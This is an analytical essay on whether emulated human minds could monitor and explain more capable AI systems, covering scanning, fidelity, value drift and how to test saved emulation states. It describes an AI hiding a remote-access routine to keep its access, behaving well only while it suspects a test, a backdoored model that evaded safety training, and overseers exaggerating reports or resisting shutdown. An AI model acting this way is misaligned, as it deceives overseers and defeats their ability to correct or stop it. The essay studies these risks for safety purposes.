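# Whether trustworthy brain emulations could oversee and explain more capable AI systems

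## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Writers on AI safety have discussed the possibility for more than a decade, mainly because an emulation might keep the values of the person it was copied from, while an AI system trained or programmed from scratch might not have human values. One proposal that grew out of this discussion is to have trustworthy emulations supervise AI systems more capable than any human. The emulations would work out what those systems are doing and explain it to people who could not have followed it alone.

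### From a brain to a running emulation

Making an emulation means scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. In the usual plan, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain after death, for instance by vitrification, which turns the tissue into a kind of glass. A machine cuts the tissue into very thin slices, and many electron microscopes working in parallel photograph them. Software then traces each neuron and its connections through the stack of images. It matches them to a library of mathematical models of neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons), which gives every traced neuron a rule for how it behaves. Finally, a powerful enough computer runs the model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings, or to a robot, so that the emulation can sense and act.

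Brain emulation requires surprisingly little theory, because engineers would need to know how the small parts of a brain behave but not how thinking arises from them. It would place very heavy demands on microscopes and computers, and the size of those demands depends on how detailed the emulation is. A plausible level of detail would include individual neurons, their connections, some of the shape of their branches, and perhaps a few variables describing the state of each synapse. It would represent the chemicals that pass between neurons as concentrations rather than as single molecules.

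The original is the person whose brain is scanned, and fidelity is how closely the emulation reproduces that person's thought and behaviour. At best, an emulation would have all of the original's knowledge, skills and values. A distorted one might do most of the same intellectual work but have some dispositions that are not quite human. An even cruder one might begin like an infant, able to learn but without the original's memories. A distorted emulation could be good enough for many kinds of paid work but might not be for oversight, because the reason for choosing an emulation as an overseer is its judgement and motives.

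Brain emulation differs from two related technologies. Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain but doesn't copy a particular person, so there is no original whose character could be a reason to trust it. An imitation model is an AI trained to reproduce a person's behaviour without a scan of their brain.

### Why people might need help

An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts on the values and intentions that people mean it to serve. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to the field, divides the work of achieving this into two problems. It uses "specification" for getting a system to do what people mean, and "assurance (or oversight)" for being able to verify that the system works as intended, which includes examining its internals and detecting unusual or unsafe behaviour after its release.

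An overseer is whoever does that checking and can object to the system's conduct or have it stopped. Today the overseer is usually a person, often helped by software. This becomes a problem when the system is better at the task than the person.

The capability gap is the difference between what an AI can do and what its overseer can do at the tasks that matter. For example, suppose an AI that maintains a power grid's control software submits a change of 40,000 lines, and the operators want an answer today. A human engineer can run the tests and see that they pass, but reading the code at 200 lines an hour would take her 200 hours. More engineers could read it faster, but they would help less if the change depended on a method that none of them understood. They would help even less if the AI had a reason to hide something in the code, because it would first make sure that the change passed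 the tests.

Habit makes the gap worse. Critics of APACHE, an expert system that gives doctors medical advice, warned years ago that as the profession came to trust such a system, doctors might act on its recommendations automatically, and anyone who disagreed might find its authority hard to challenge. A person still formally approves every decision, but may not have the time, knowledge or confidence to refuse.

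Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer check the work of a stronger system. Using brain emulations as overseers would be one such method. It is unusual because it is meant to make the overseer more capable while keeping it recognisably human.

### How the chain would run

The full version of the proposal has four steps. The monitored AI, which is the more capable system, acts or proposes to act. The emulation examines the action or proposal and explains its findings to people, who then decide.

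In the power-grid case, suppose the overseer is an emulation of that same engineer with a speed-up of 100, so she experiences 100 hours for every hour on the clock. Her 200 hours of reading now take two. She could look at the code and at the AI's chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts). She could perhaps also examine the AI's internal states with tools from interpretability, the study of what those states represent and compute. She then reports to the operators that one routine opens a remote connection the task did not call for, and that the AI appears to have included it to keep its access after the job ended. The operators reject the change.

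The example is an easy case for the proposal. Speed only helped the engineer get through the amount of reading. If the routine had rested on mathematics that she could not have learned in a lifetime, two hundred hours might have helped her no more than two. The operators did not inspect the code themselves but relied on her word, which is better than relying on the AI's only if they have better grounds for believing her.

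Another choice is who can halt the AI. An emulation that could do so on its own authority could react within seconds, which may matter if the AI acts quickly. But people would learn of the decision only afterwards, and they would have given a good deal of control to a mind running much faster than theirs.

### Monitoring, explaining and alignment research

Discussions of emulation and AI safety tend to treat three different jobs as one. Evidence that supports giving an emulation one of these jobs may provide little support for giving it the other two.

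Monitoring means watching a particular AI at work and raising the alarm, or stopping the AI, when something looks wrong. The monitor needs access at the right moment, quick reactions, and a tolerable rate of false alarms, but it does not strictly need to give reasons. Sniffer dogs are useful to customs officers even though they cannot explain their alerts. Similarly, an emulation whose past alarms had proved right could be valuable even if nobody could follow its reasons for raising them.

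Explaining an AI's behaviour requires more than overseeing it. The emulation has to tell people what the AI did and why, and its explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reports the reasons that actually produced the behaviour. This is harder than producing a plausible story. People may also struggle to understand an accurate explanation, so the job includes teaching as well as detection. But explanation may be less urgent than oversight, because an explanation of last month's decisions can still be useful.

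In alignment research, the emulation works as a scientist studying how to build aligned AI systems. It doesn't need a live connection to any dangerous system, and human colleagues can review its results at their own pace, over years if necessary. Speed and copying help most directly here, since a field with a thousand times more researcher-hours should get further. A mediocre researcher wastes time and money, whereas a mediocre monitor lets something through while everyone else has relaxed because a monitor is on duty. A dishonest researcher, however, could plant an error in a design that others go on to use.

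### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave three reasons why emulations might be safer than other AI. People would understand their performance better, they would inherit human motives, and they would lead to a slower takeoff, the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

None of the three is secure. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the passage, raises doubts about each. Knowing how humans perform does little to predict how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can also design an AI to be understandable. An emulation may need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to do economically useful work, and humans are often not very nice. It is also unclear why emulations would slow the takeoff. A slow takeoff might be easier to control, but it also makes power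 more likely to end up divided among several parties, which the summary counts as a drawback.

These reasons suggest a case for emulation overseers. People would have some idea how far to trust such an overseer's warnings, the overseer would want to give them, and there would be more time to act on them. Bostrom, however, was asking whether the world would do better if emulations arrived before other kinds of advanced AI. His argument comes closest to oversight when he considers what happens afterwards. A world with emulations may still go on to build more capable AI, and so pass through a second dangerous transition. That transition should be less explosive, since emulations would already be numerous and fast. The new AI would also probably be easier to control if its controllers were cognitively closer to it. This argument concerns how well a whole society of emulations would cope, and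 he does not discuss an emulation that reads another system's work and reports on it to biological people. On the broader question, he concludes only that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, and that the balance is unclear once the second is included.

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts Bostrom's considerations and puts a slightly different one first, which is that emulations could be more interpretable than other human-level AI because people have so much experience of understanding human intelligence. That experience would help people understand emulations. But an emulation acting as an overseer would also need to understand an AI that may be nothing like a brain, and experience with human minds is less obviously helpful there.

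Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* came closer to describing the jobs that emulations would do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability in all areas.) The talk presented joint work with Carl Shulman, who also wrote in 2010 on how to get trustworthy emulations, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published the transcript. Most of her case is about research. Suppose that one side in an arms race is four years ahead, as she said the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and that its emulations run a thousand times faster than people. That side would then have four thousand years of thinking time in which to design safety measures.

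Salamon mentions monitoring once in the talk, in passing. Emulations would get faster as computers did, which she thought would have advantages for "keeping track of the AI programs they were experimenting with". In this scenario, the emulations monitor their own experiments and don't report to anyone outside. She also thought that emulation would not be a stable end state, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it sooner. She was least sure whether emulation could come before AGI.

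*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), which is about choosing the first person to emulate, suggests emulating a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, partly so that a single emulation that went wrong would not be on its own. The emulations would again do research, with some supervision of one another, and their most important task would be to develop safeguards for humanity. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compared the safety of three routes to AGI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a brain outright. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth thought emulation was likely the best path to safe AGI, especially if the people emulated were particularly moral. The review also warns that an emulation may turn out less moral than its original, because its environment and abilities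 would be so different. Eth's comparison concerns the safety of the emulation itself as an AGI, not its use to oversee another system.

The claim that emulations could monitor AIs has been made explicitly, mostly in informal writing. The argument is that if hardware is no great constraint, emulations could run much faster than people and so should be better able to monitor AIs' behaviour. A related argument is that emulations would be far cheaper to consult than biological people, which would make it practical to involve a human mind at many more points while an AI is being built or used. Some writers go further and suggest that emulations could control AIs. Emulations that already exist when powerful AI appears would share some of its digital advantages, and might be able to control unsafe systems until somebody builds safe ones. These writers mean this as a stopgap, since they expect AI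 systems to outdo emulations in every field eventually.

The phrase "scalable oversight" enters the discussion of emulation with Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford. Its organisers describe emulation as a way to get software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", which assumes a good deal. Discussion notes near the end list ways that progress in emulation might help AI safety, including "scalable oversight mechanisms" and new feedback loops for training AI on human judgements. Separately, the notes suggest that emulations, being potentially easier to align than AGI, could help to solve the alignment problem and give humans a competitive edge. The report does not describe how scalable oversight would work or specify that emulations would be the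 overseers, so the phrase could equally cover tools developed during the research. The participants also recorded the worry that a deeper understanding of human cognition might speed up AI, and the organisers call the whole discussion exploratory and speculative.

A year later, Mineault and colleagues catalogued eight ways in which neuroscience could help AI safety. They put detailed brain simulation under "simulation" because, they argue, an emulated human mind would have all the safety-relevant properties of the original and so would be relevant to every part of the problem. They list better models of cognition and the use of neuroscience methods to look inside AI systems under assurance, but none of the eight involves an emulation monitoring another AI.

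The full chain, which ends with an explanation to people, combines ideas from several sources. Bostrom gave reasons to trust emulations more than other AI, Salamon contributed the research programme and the point about speed, and the Foresight participants contributed the vocabulary of oversight. None of them should be read as having endorsed the whole chain.

### What would have to be true

The proposal works only if five conditions all hold, so it is less likely to succeed than any one of them is to hold. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance (an illustrative figure), the chance of all five holding would be about one in three.

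1. The emulation is trustworthy, in that it keeps its original's judgement and good motives closely enough, and for long enough, for people to rely on its reports.
2. It has enough extra capacity, whether from speed-up, from copies of itself or from other improvements, to keep up with an AI that people cannot follow unaided.
3. It gains real insight into the monitored AI, finding out what that system is doing and why, even where the system conceals it.
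4. It gives people a faithful explanation, in terms that they can understand and at least partly check.
5. It arrives in time, before people come to depend on AI systems that they have no other adequate way to oversee.

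## Whether an emulation would be as trustworthy as the person copied

The power company might pick its engineer for emulation because, over twenty years, she has reported faults when keeping quiet would have been easier. The case for trusting her emulation has three premises: she is trustworthy, the copy keeps whatever made her so, and life as an emulation doesn't undo it. This argument is attractive because it draws on a long record of conduct, which no newly built AI has. But she earned that record as a biological human with colleagues, a professional licence and a need for sleep, and her emulation may have none of these.

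### The person

Having human values is different from caring about what other humans value, but some advocates assume that the person copied is trustworthy because she is human. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a working group that credited emulation with the potential to produce "aligned by default" entities with superhuman capabilities, a phrase that blurs this difference. An embezzler has ordinary human values, such as wanting comfort, status and a good school for his children, but he is not aligned with the people whose pensions he takes. An agent aligned with humanity in the strict sense would want to survive only so that it could go on helping, and even devoted parents fall far short of that.

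Oversight may not need anyone so selfless. Passengers trust pilots who are thinking about their pay, and this mostly works because airlines, regulators and co-pilots check on each pilot. Similarly, the engineer reported faults partly out of conscience, and partly because the law protected her and a colleague would have noticed if she hadn't. A scan could copy her conscience and her memories of those conditions, but whoever runs the emulation would have to recreate the conditions.

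Eth is fairly optimistic that the first people uploaded would be ethical. He argues that more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially given the high stakes and public debate over the choice. He concedes that unethical people might still have the means to get themselves uploaded.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* proposes a three-stage process for choosing whom to emulate. After an open call for volunteers, applicants take deliberately long and tedious tests of their disposition, values and intelligence. The most promising then live with one another and with the researchers for as long as the budget allows, because people describe themselves too favourably on application forms. The process would rule out anyone with a significant brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial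 and narcissistic personality disorder. It would also rule out the research team and their relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer. It favours people who care about the welfare of others and have little interest in power.

Most of this is sensible, but it is better suited to choosing a pleasant first emulation than a good overseer. The paper also recommends a passive person with an aversion to conflict. An overseer has to tell people to stop when they want to go ahead, so a history of unpopular objections would be a better qualification. Living with the researchers would show how candidates behave while others are watching, but not how they behave unobserved. The choice would be contentious even if the tests worked well. If the selectors prized careful philosophical thinking, for example, they might choose a group far less religious than the public it was meant to serve, and many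 people would refuse to accept the result.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, raises a deeper worry that applies even to the best candidates. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike the ones they learned from, and an adversary can design inputs that make them fail. Dai argues that human values probably have the same two weaknesses, which he includes among "human safety problems". People formed their moral reactions in a narrow range of circumstances, and he suspects that those reactions become close to random outside a small, ill-defined set of situations.

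In one of his examples, somebody discovers that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, intends to restart it, or knows that identical creatures are alive in another copy? Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Most people don't have clear intuitions about all of these questions.

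The disagreement is about how far reasoning can help. One reply to Dai is that people can notice when they are out of their depth and start reasoning explicitly, which already works in settings very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But they can also err in the same direction, as when people argue their way to a conclusion they already wanted, and some wrong arguments are very persuasive. Another reply treats instinct as the safeguard, because a grand theory of society may recommend killing a whole class of people, and people object to it on instinct.

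None of these replies removes the problem for an overseer. The engineer's twenty good years were all spent on power grids, and a more capable AI would routinely present her with unfamiliar choices. If it were trying to evade her oversight, it would look for the cases where her judgement was worst. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Dai still listed dangers from the interaction of human nature and AI design among the neglected problems. When a reader asked whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made progress on the problems he had raised, he answered that not much came to mind.

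### What the copy might lose

Even if the company has found the right person, a distorted copy could keep her skills and lose part of her character. *AGI Safety Literature Review* summarises Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. So if an emulation solves engineering problems as well as the original person did, that is only indirect evidence that it shares her scruples.

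Some brain conditions and drugs can change a person's character while leaving their intelligence largely intact. The evidence comes from human patients, so it only shows what can happen in the kind of system that an emulation would copy. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, can score normally on intelligence tests and still make ruinous decisions about money, work and friends. In one form of frontotemporal dementia, empathy and self-restraint fade while memory is still fairly good, and patients often don't notice the change in themselves. Some people who take dopamine-like drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively, and the urge often fades when a doctor lowers the dose. People who have lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain may trust faces that most others find suspicious, and a similar tendency would be a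 problem in an overseer.

Errors in making an emulation could plausibly have similar effects. The software that traces neurons from image to image could miss the long fibres that link the frontal lobes to regions involved in emotion, which would have the same effect as an injury there. Electron microscopes record the shape of a synapse well but reveal much less about how strongly it responds to dopamine or serotonin. The people building the emulation might have to use average strengths instead, which could make the emulation of an unusually cautious woman less cautious than she was. The engineer used to feel her heart race before a risky decision, and a simulated body without stress hormones might not give her emulation that warning. Errors in the rules by which synapses change with experience would perhaps be the hardest to catch, because the emulation could match her perfectly at first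 and only later start to learn slightly wrong lessons from its experiences.

Eth thinks minor mistakes may be tolerable, because the brain is resilient to small perturbations and nobody has reason to expect the same of an AI built from scratch. This is a good argument about random errors. If a scan missed one synapse in a thousand, scattered across the brain, the neighbouring synapses would probably make up for most of the loss. The argument is much weaker for errors in the model of a neuron, because these would recur in every neuron of that type and push in the same direction. A drug can turn a careful person into a gambler in much the same way, by making a modest change to many cells at once.

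Eth's broader argument is another reason to worry about emulations that are almost accurate. He plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain, and the curve is shaped like a J. Safety falls at first as AI becomes more brain-like, because a messier system is harder to align with any chosen set of values. It rises again only when the resemblance is close enough to bring human values with it, and emulations are at the top of that rise. The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on measurements, so nobody knows how steep the final rise is. If empathy depends on details that scanners capture last, an almost accurate emulation could be near the bottom of the curve and still sound like an accurate one.

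An interview would be a poor way to check whether an emulation's judgment had changed. People with frontal lobe damage can often say what a sensible person would do in a hypothetical dilemma, yet act quite differently in their own lives. Their trouble shows up over weeks, in unstructured decisions with real consequences. The emulation could not be relied on to report a change either, since its altered reactions might feel like its own.

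Engineers could unintentionally make an emulation's faults harder to detect. They would naturally adjust the model until it talked like the original person, which would remove the faults that conversation reveals and leave the others. If the scan had destroyed the brain, nobody could ask the original new questions to compare answers. The person's friends would be better judges than the engineers, but they would have a strong reason to want the emulation to be the person they knew. More demanding tests, including tests on copies of the emulation, could find some of the faults that an interview misses.

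### What the new life might do to her

Even a faithful copy of a trustworthy person would wake up in circumstances that no human has experienced. *AGI Safety Literature Review* warns that these circumstances might make the copy less moral, a concern it traces to Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It doesn't explain how this might happen, but several mechanisms are easy to describe.

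If an emulation runs 100 times faster than a human, an operator who takes thirty seconds to answer a question keeps her waiting for fifty minutes of her time. While he sleeps for eight hours, she lives through more than a month. She could slow down to talk to him, but only by giving up some of the speed that made her useful. Long solitary confinement often does people serious psychological harm, so she would need company, and only other emulations could keep up with her. Their company would probably spare her the worst of the loneliness. But her friends and neighbours would then be emulations, while the people she was protecting would speak to her only occasionally and very slowly, and she might not stay loyal to them.

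She would also soon be older than any human has ever been, since a year of continuous running at that speed would be a century to her, and the longest human life on record is 122 years. Adults' personalities tend to be fairly stable, but the evidence covers decades, not centuries, and comes from people who live among others of their own kind. *Uploading Brain into Computer* claims that a deathless emulation seems highly likely to turn malicious at some point, but it offers no mechanism, and nobody knows enough to support that claim. It is safer to conclude that her record would become a less and less reliable guide to her as the subjective years passed.

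With that much time to think, she could also be argued out of her values, or argue herself out of them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that start from the evolutionary origins of human moral beliefs. If natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they were true, perhaps people should give many of them up. Dale and Saad propose testing AI systems with such arguments, because a system that becomes unaligned in response to them is probably susceptible to other failures too.

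The analogy with an emulation is imperfect, since she would start with human feelings as well as human beliefs. Many philosophers find these arguments hard to answer and still keep their promises. But they have only a few decades to think about them, and they have families and students to return to. An emulation that spent a subjective century on the question might take the conclusion more seriously, and might regard the change as progress.

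An emulation could change more quickly by modifying itself. Its memory, mood and attention would be settings in a computer program, and some changes to them would be tempting. Eth acknowledges that each modification would risk value drift, but he expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into agents they did not want to be.

A formal result partly supports him. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes an argument that agents should not want to change their own goals, since their future selves would then do less of what they now value. The argument holds only if the agent judges possible futures by its present goals, can predict how a modification would affect its later behaviour, and has present goals that do not themselves endorse the modification.

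People don't fit these assumptions very well. They often act from habit or a passing mood without comparing possible futures. The effects of a change would be especially hard to predict in an emulation, because its builders can make it without understanding how thinking arises from its parts. Many people also want to be calmer, braver or more patient. The engineer might turn down her anxiety so that she could work longer shifts, and lose the doubt that made her check things twice. Even if each change had only an independent 1 per cent chance of harming her judgement (an illustrative figure), a hundred changes would have a 63 per cent chance of harming it at least once.

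Power is the other familiar danger. Very few autocrats have governed in the interests of their people, although they are a biased sample, since most of them sought power. The overseer would have some power even if she could not halt anything herself, because operators who can't follow the AI without her will tend to do as she recommends. She could misuse this power even with good motives. Suppose she has twice caught the AI concealing something, and the operators ignored her both times. The third time, she exaggerates to make sure they listen, so her report is no longer faithful.

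Eth points out that none of the world's roughly seven billion human-level minds had managed to take it over. Like Bostrom, he expects a slower takeoff, which would give people time to intervene. This reasoning is fair for one emulation running at ordinary speed. But a thousand copies running 100 times faster would do 100,000 person-years of thinking in a year, and they would start out agreeing with one another about nearly everything.

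### Drift across a population

The drift discussed so far is a change of mind in a single emulation. Rao summarises a talk at the 2024 workshop by Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford on how evolutionary theory might apply to the values of emulations. Avramidou starts from the defenders' position that a successful emulation should have the same values as a biological human, so nobody has to specify its initial values. She then asks which entities natural selection would act on, who would benefit from it in the long run, and who would adapt as a result. She answers that fitness determines who benefits in the long run, while changes in behaviour and values depend on the environment.

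Emulations would be well suited to this kind of selection because people could copy them so easily. Suppose that a company starts with equal numbers of strict and lenient overseers. The lenient ones raise fewer alarms and hold up fewer projects, so managers prefer them, and the ratio of lenient to strict copies grows by 10 per cent each quarter. After five years, about 87 per cent of the overseers are lenient. The company's oversight is now much weaker, although no manager decided to weaken it and no overseer's values changed. Each overseer could still pass a test of whether she resembles her original.

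Avramidou argues that people can respond to the danger she describes by shaping the environment for positive outcomes. She urges attention to emulations' incentives to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves and cooperate with humans, and to how humans might gain as secondary beneficiaries. In the company's case, managers could plant known faults in the AI's work and copy the overseers who found them, so that vigilance would spread. Better still, they could stop letting an overseer's popularity with managers affect how many copies are made.

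Shaping the environment could also protect an individual emulation. Dai suggests that an emulation would be safer than a human if it lived in a familiar and supportive virtual world, with company, beyond the reach of powerful manipulators. Another researcher doubted that people reasoning from such a shelter would judge a situation better than people who were in it. The reply was that the sheltered emulations could choose whatever experiences they thought would improve their judgement. An overseer could perhaps return to the shelter between shifts, but she can't stay there while working, because her job is to deal with a powerful agent that may be trying to manipulate her.

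The weakness of Avramidou's reply is that whoever shapes the emulations may have other priorities. Eth considers the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. Employers there would select emulations, and adjustments to their minds, for profit. Eth concedes that this pressure would probably overwhelm any early preference for ethical people. The result might not be all bad, because Hanson also sees at least weak evidence that most emulations would be more law-abiding and trustworthy than most people are today. But emulations that employers find trustworthy would not necessarily report those employers for wrongdoing.

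### The case for trusting her anyway

Defenders of emulation can accept most of these objections because their claim is comparative. Eth compares emulation with an AI built from the ground up, whose makers would have to work out how to align it with any values at all and then specify human values in a form it could use. He asks how anyone would explicitly specify fairness or happiness. An emulation of a fair-minded woman would start with her sense of fairness, including the exceptions she could never have written down.

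Developments since 2017 have narrowed this advantage. Developers now begin by training AI models on vast amounts of human material, as the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out, and the models learn a great deal about fairness without anyone having to define it. We don't yet know whether they care about fairness, or would keep caring when it is inconvenient. A good emulation would still have an advantage, because it would copy whatever made the engineer act on her sense of fairness as well as her understanding of it.

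The defence also rests on people's long experience with human motives. They know that officials take bribes, guards get bored and experts hate to admit mistakes, so they have invented audits, rotas and second signatures. Eth adds that psychology and psychiatry would help to diagnose antisocial tendencies in an emulation, whereas no comparable field exists for an AI built from scratch. This experience is a weaker guide to a mind that has lived for three hundred years among copies of itself, but even partial knowledge of how an overseer is likely to fail is useful when nobody can predict how the alternative system would fail.

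*AGI Safety Literature Review* cites Jilk and colleagues, who defended brain-inspired AI by arguing that it will probably be hard to prove properties of any AGI. The review leaves open whether mathematical guarantees will ever justify more confidence than people could have in an emulation. The sensible comparison is therefore between kinds of imperfect evidence, and a long record of good conduct by the person copied is fairly good evidence that the emulation can be trusted.

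### Human-like and safe to rely on

That defence is strongest as a case for expecting emulations to be human-like, which is different from being safe to rely on as overseers. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines an argument that AI built with current methods will end in catastrophe. The argument holds only if a superintelligent AI both most wants a world that humans would find basically valueless and is in a position to get what it wants. Human-like motives make the first condition less likely but don't affect the second, and people with entirely human motives have done terrible things when nobody could stop them.

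A system such as a smoke alarm can be safe to rely on without being human-like or sharing its owner's values. An emulated overseer has to meet a few more demanding requirements. She must report accurately when the truth is unwelcome, keep her judgement in unfamiliar situations, and go on doing both for as long as she is in the post. A copy might manage all of that if the original person was suitable, the copying was done well and the emulation was kept in decent conditions. She must also let people correct her, retrain her or switch her off when they think she has gone wrong, even if she is sure she hasn't. Very few people would agree to that, so her resemblance to a human counts against her on this requirement.

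## Testing and supervising emulations, and what they are owed

Because the power company's emulated engineer would be software, the company could test and control her in ways no employer can with human staff, rather than relying only on her willingness to accept correction. It could save her exact mental state and restart her from it as often as it liked. It could run two copies from the same saved state, offer a bribe to only one, and attribute any difference in their behavior to the bribe. It could also decide what each copy knows, who she can talk to and how long she runs.

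### What a saved mind makes possible

Salamon described the basic idea in her talk on emulation as a platform for safe AGI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) dates to the AGI-11 conference in 2011. Whoever ran an emulation could "carefully test and retest somebody", starting the person from the beginning each time, and then give her a narrow role in a larger system. Salamon illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and conceded that moral objections might prevent anyone from doing it. She gave monitoring more weight in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for the same conference, where she argued that many copies of fast emulations would make it easier to monitor later AI systems that were less like humans.

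Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had already explained how saved states might produce workers with stable motives. Testers put copies of one saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly while it runs. If they are satisfied, they make as many working copies as they need from that same state. Each copy is replaced by a fresh one after a limited time, so value drift has little chance to build up. The scheme works best with people who accept their own deletion, and Shulman's "superorganisms" are groups of related emulations who would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

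He also described how such copies could inspect one another's work. Two countries that distrusted each other could staff a joint inspection team with copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, but only in short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them. The inspectors would regularly return to a saved state, forgetting any secrets they had seen. This arrangement suits monitoring quite well but explanation badly, because an overseer limited to short messages can't teach anyone how a complicated system works.

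Resetting the engineer also causes problems. She needs 200 hours to read the AI's code, and if the company resets her every evening, she will never finish. Shulman proposes saving a new state once she has learned the material and making copies from that. But if something in the code has misled her, every later copy will start out misled. The AI may also learn more over repeated resets than she does. If it finds an argument that persuades her, the same argument will probably work on each fresh copy, and none of them will remember having heard it.

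These methods would work equally well for a bad employer, because the tests select for loyalty to whoever designs them. Shulman warns that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one approved mind, and that this could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

### What 3,000 clean runs would prove

Suppose the company gives the engineer 3,000 chances to betray it, each in a separate run, and she takes none of them. If her true rate of betrayal were one in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. So if the runs are independent, the company can be 95 per cent confident that her rate is below about one in a thousand. At that confidence level, the upper limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of one in a million would take about three million runs.

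No employer has evidence this good about a human being, but a company with a large staff of emulated overseers would need better evidence. If a thousand copies each made ten decisions a day, they would have 10,000 daily chances to betray the company. A betrayal rate just under 0.1 per cent would mean nearly ten betrayals a day.

The limit also applies only to situations like those in the tests. Perhaps she would side with the AI if it convinced her that the operators were about to cut off a city's power to break a strike. If the testers never thought of that case, 3,000 clean runs would not show how she would respond to it, and a capable AI could search for such a case.

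Reruns of one mind also may not be independent. If the software has no randomness and the company replays one scene 3,000 times, every run will give the same result, and the company will learn no more than it did from the first. If the testers instead write 30 scenes and run each one 100 times with trivial changes, and she reacts in the same way to every version of a scene, the company has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. The testers could avoid this by drawing a new situation at random for every run, from the same range that she will meet in the job. That would give a sound estimate for the mind in the saved state, but not for a copy who has since spent six months at work.

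Copies of an emulation made from the same state share the same weaknesses, so a situation that led one copy to betray the people it works for would probably lead any other copy that faced it to do the same. Having ten copies vote would therefore add little protection. An emulation of a different person would be a better check.

The engineer might also realise that she was in a test. Bradley and Saad point out that an emulation with human self-awareness could behave well to get out, much as a prisoner can follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims (*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, 2025). She would remember volunteering for the scan, and she might well have read about this kind of testing. If she knew that the company ran 3,000 tests for every real posting, then on waking she should think the odds were 3,000 to one that she was in a test. A disloyal copy would then lose very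 little by behaving well until she had proof that she was out.

The testers can respond by staging false releases, and by leaving her in some doubt even after the real one. The doubt might restrain a disloyal copy for a while, but it would fade after months of events too detailed for anyone to fake. It could also lead an honest overseer to mistake a real emergency for another drill.

In an analogous experiment on today's language models, cited by Bradley and Saad, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behavior. Because the researchers trained it in deliberately, the experiment shows that such behavior can survive safety training, not that an emulation would develop it. Shulman's idea of observing the software directly could avoid this problem,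 but nobody knows how to tell from the activity of simulated neurons whether an emulation is loyal.

### Using emulations that nobody trusts yet

So far the company has had a faithful copy of a good person to test. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers a worse case. He assumes that emulations could multiply and speed up very quickly if computing power is abundant, and that gradual progress may produce useful but distorted emulations before faithful ones. The early ones might resemble amnesiacs with brain damage. Engineers might also have altered them gradually, often in new ways, to make them more productive.

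A business or state that waited for trustworthy emulations would risk giving its rivals an enormous advantage. The longer the wait, the more likely it becomes that somebody will widely deploy untrustworthy ones. Shulman therefore proposes shortening the wait by having untrusted emulations do the research needed for trustworthy ones, while people supervise them to prevent escape or sabotage. He accepts that supervision would slow the work, since the emulations would keep having to wait for humans, but he argues that using them could still make the research much faster.

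How much faster depends mainly on how much easier it is to check the work than to do it. Take a project that would occupy human researchers for ten years, and emulations with a speed-up of 100, who could do it in just over a month. If human checking takes 5 per cent as long as the original project would have, it adds six months, and the whole project runs about 17 times faster than it would have without emulations. If checking takes 20 per cent as long, it adds two years and the gain falls below five times. (These figures are illustrative, and assume that the emulations stop while the humans check.)

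Much of the research would probably be fairly easy to check. For example, supervisors could test a new model of a synapse against recordings from living tissue, whoever proposed it. Emulations would also have roughly human ability, so supervisors could hope to understand their work even if they couldn't keep up with it. This would make emulations much easier to supervise than an AI whose methods nobody can follow.

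An emulation's character is harder to check than its synapses. A saboteur could plant a slow-acting fault that no early test would catch. The workers could also cause harm without intending to, because if their own sense of what is normal had shifted, they might sincerely regard a slightly inhuman successor as a success. So the proposal is most convincing for scanning and modelling, and least convincing for the final decision about which emulation deserves trust.

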